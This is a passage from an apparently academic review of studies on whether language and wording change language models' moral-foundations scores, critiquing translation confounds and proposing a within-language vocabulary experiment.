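On equality and authority, the two models' results moved in opposite directions even though both models were given the same translations. Translation differences therefore can't be the whole cause, unless the models interpreted the same words differently.

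Mistral NeMo scored lower in the Eastern languages on all six foundations, which looks more like a change in how it used the scale than a change in values. If we subtract its overall average for each group of languages, three of the six differences reverse, and equality, authority and purity are higher in the Eastern languages. Authority goes from 0.27 lower to 0.18 higher. With this adjustment, Mistral NeMo shifts in the same direction as GPT-4o mini on equality and authority, so the two models may have disagreed there only in how they used the scale. The general drop could come from the translated answer options, such as "describes me fairly well", or from a bias toward low numbers.

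Different scores in different languages don't necessarily support Aksoy's conclusion that the models adapt to each language and don't impose English norms on all of them. The models' answers in Arabic and Japanese were further from those of human respondents than their answers in English were. The 100 runs also make the differences look highly significant without showing that another translation of the same items would produce them.

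In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues studied an older kind of model, which turns sentences into embeddings but doesn't write answers. They put good and bad verbs into questions such as "Should I…?" and found the direction in which the questions' embeddings differed most. They then scored other sentences along this direction, from about −1 for bad to 1 for good.

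Single words had a large influence on the scores. A multilingual model scored "Pure poison" −0.69 in English but scored the German equivalent, "Pures Gift", 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". A model trained only on German scored the same German phrase −0.61, so the error came from the multilingual model and not from what German speakers mean by *Gift*.

The team also scored the items of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. To get coherent results, they had to simplify many items, remove negations and replace some wording that the models scored as strongly negative. This shows that wording affected the scores even within a single language. But the researchers reworded some items because their scores looked wrong, so more coherent results don't show that the new scores were right. Even after these changes, the pattern of scores did not match human answers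 from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China.

Current assistants handle negation far better and would rarely mistake *Gift*, German for "poison", for a present. They also write out their reasoning, which made the crossed design possible. The mismatch with human values has persisted. When Farid and colleagues used native speakers' moral foundations scores to predict models' choices, they found few significant links, and none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

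### Changing the words and keeping the language

To attribute a difference to vocabulary, researchers have to change the words while keeping the language the same. Li and colleagues did this while checking their translations. They had used DeepSeek-R1 to translate the Reddit stories into Chinese, and they repeated the test with translations from Google Translate. The average gap between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

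The researchers take this as a sign that their results don't depend on one translator, and the reasoning effect was still about twice the story effect. The difference between the translators could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but if the estimates are accurate, the choice of Chinese wording accounts for about half of the gap. Part of that may come from changes to the setting. DeepSeek had instructions to make cultural adaptations where appropriate, and in one story it replaced YouTube with the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message with a WeChat link. A model could reasonably infer from these details that the narrator lives in China.

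Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of wording. They paraphrased each question four times, asked the questions in up to 25 languages and translated every answer into English. They trained a program to represent the values in the answers. A classifier using this representation correctly identified both the model and the original language of an answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. On questions unrelated to values, it was correct only about 2.6 per cent of the time.

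The answers therefore remain distinctive in some way after they are translated into English. But translation also removes any concern that depends on a word like *xiao*, and the researchers used the paraphrases to cancel out the effect of wording, not to measure it.

Jain and Chopra gave Qwen3 14B factual questions about different cultures and found that its accuracy varied significantly between languages. As a simpler control, they added different random strings of characters to the questions, which made no comparable difference. This rules out that any disturbance of the text would have the same effect. Random characters are a poor substitute for rewording, though, because they don't change what the question means.

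The crossed design needs a similar baseline. Translating the Reddit stories changed about 18 per cent of verdicts, but rewriting them in English might also have changed many. If English paraphrases changed 12 per cent, only the remaining 6 percentage points would need an explanation involving Chinese.

None of these studies shows that a language's lexicon caused a difference in a model's answers. An experiment could test this by starting with words that divide up moral concerns differently in two languages. In the earlier example, a model calls spitting "immoral" 11 times out of 100 in English and *bu daode* 70 times in Mandarin. If it called spitting *bu hefa* (illegal) only 15 times, changing the word within Mandarin would move the answer by 55 points, nearly as much as the 59-point gap between *bu daode* and "immoral". The choice of word would be enough to produce a gap of that size, with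 no change in how the model evaluates spitting. Repeating the questions in several paraphrases, with the reasoning language held constant, would show whether the word or the rest of the sentence was responsible.
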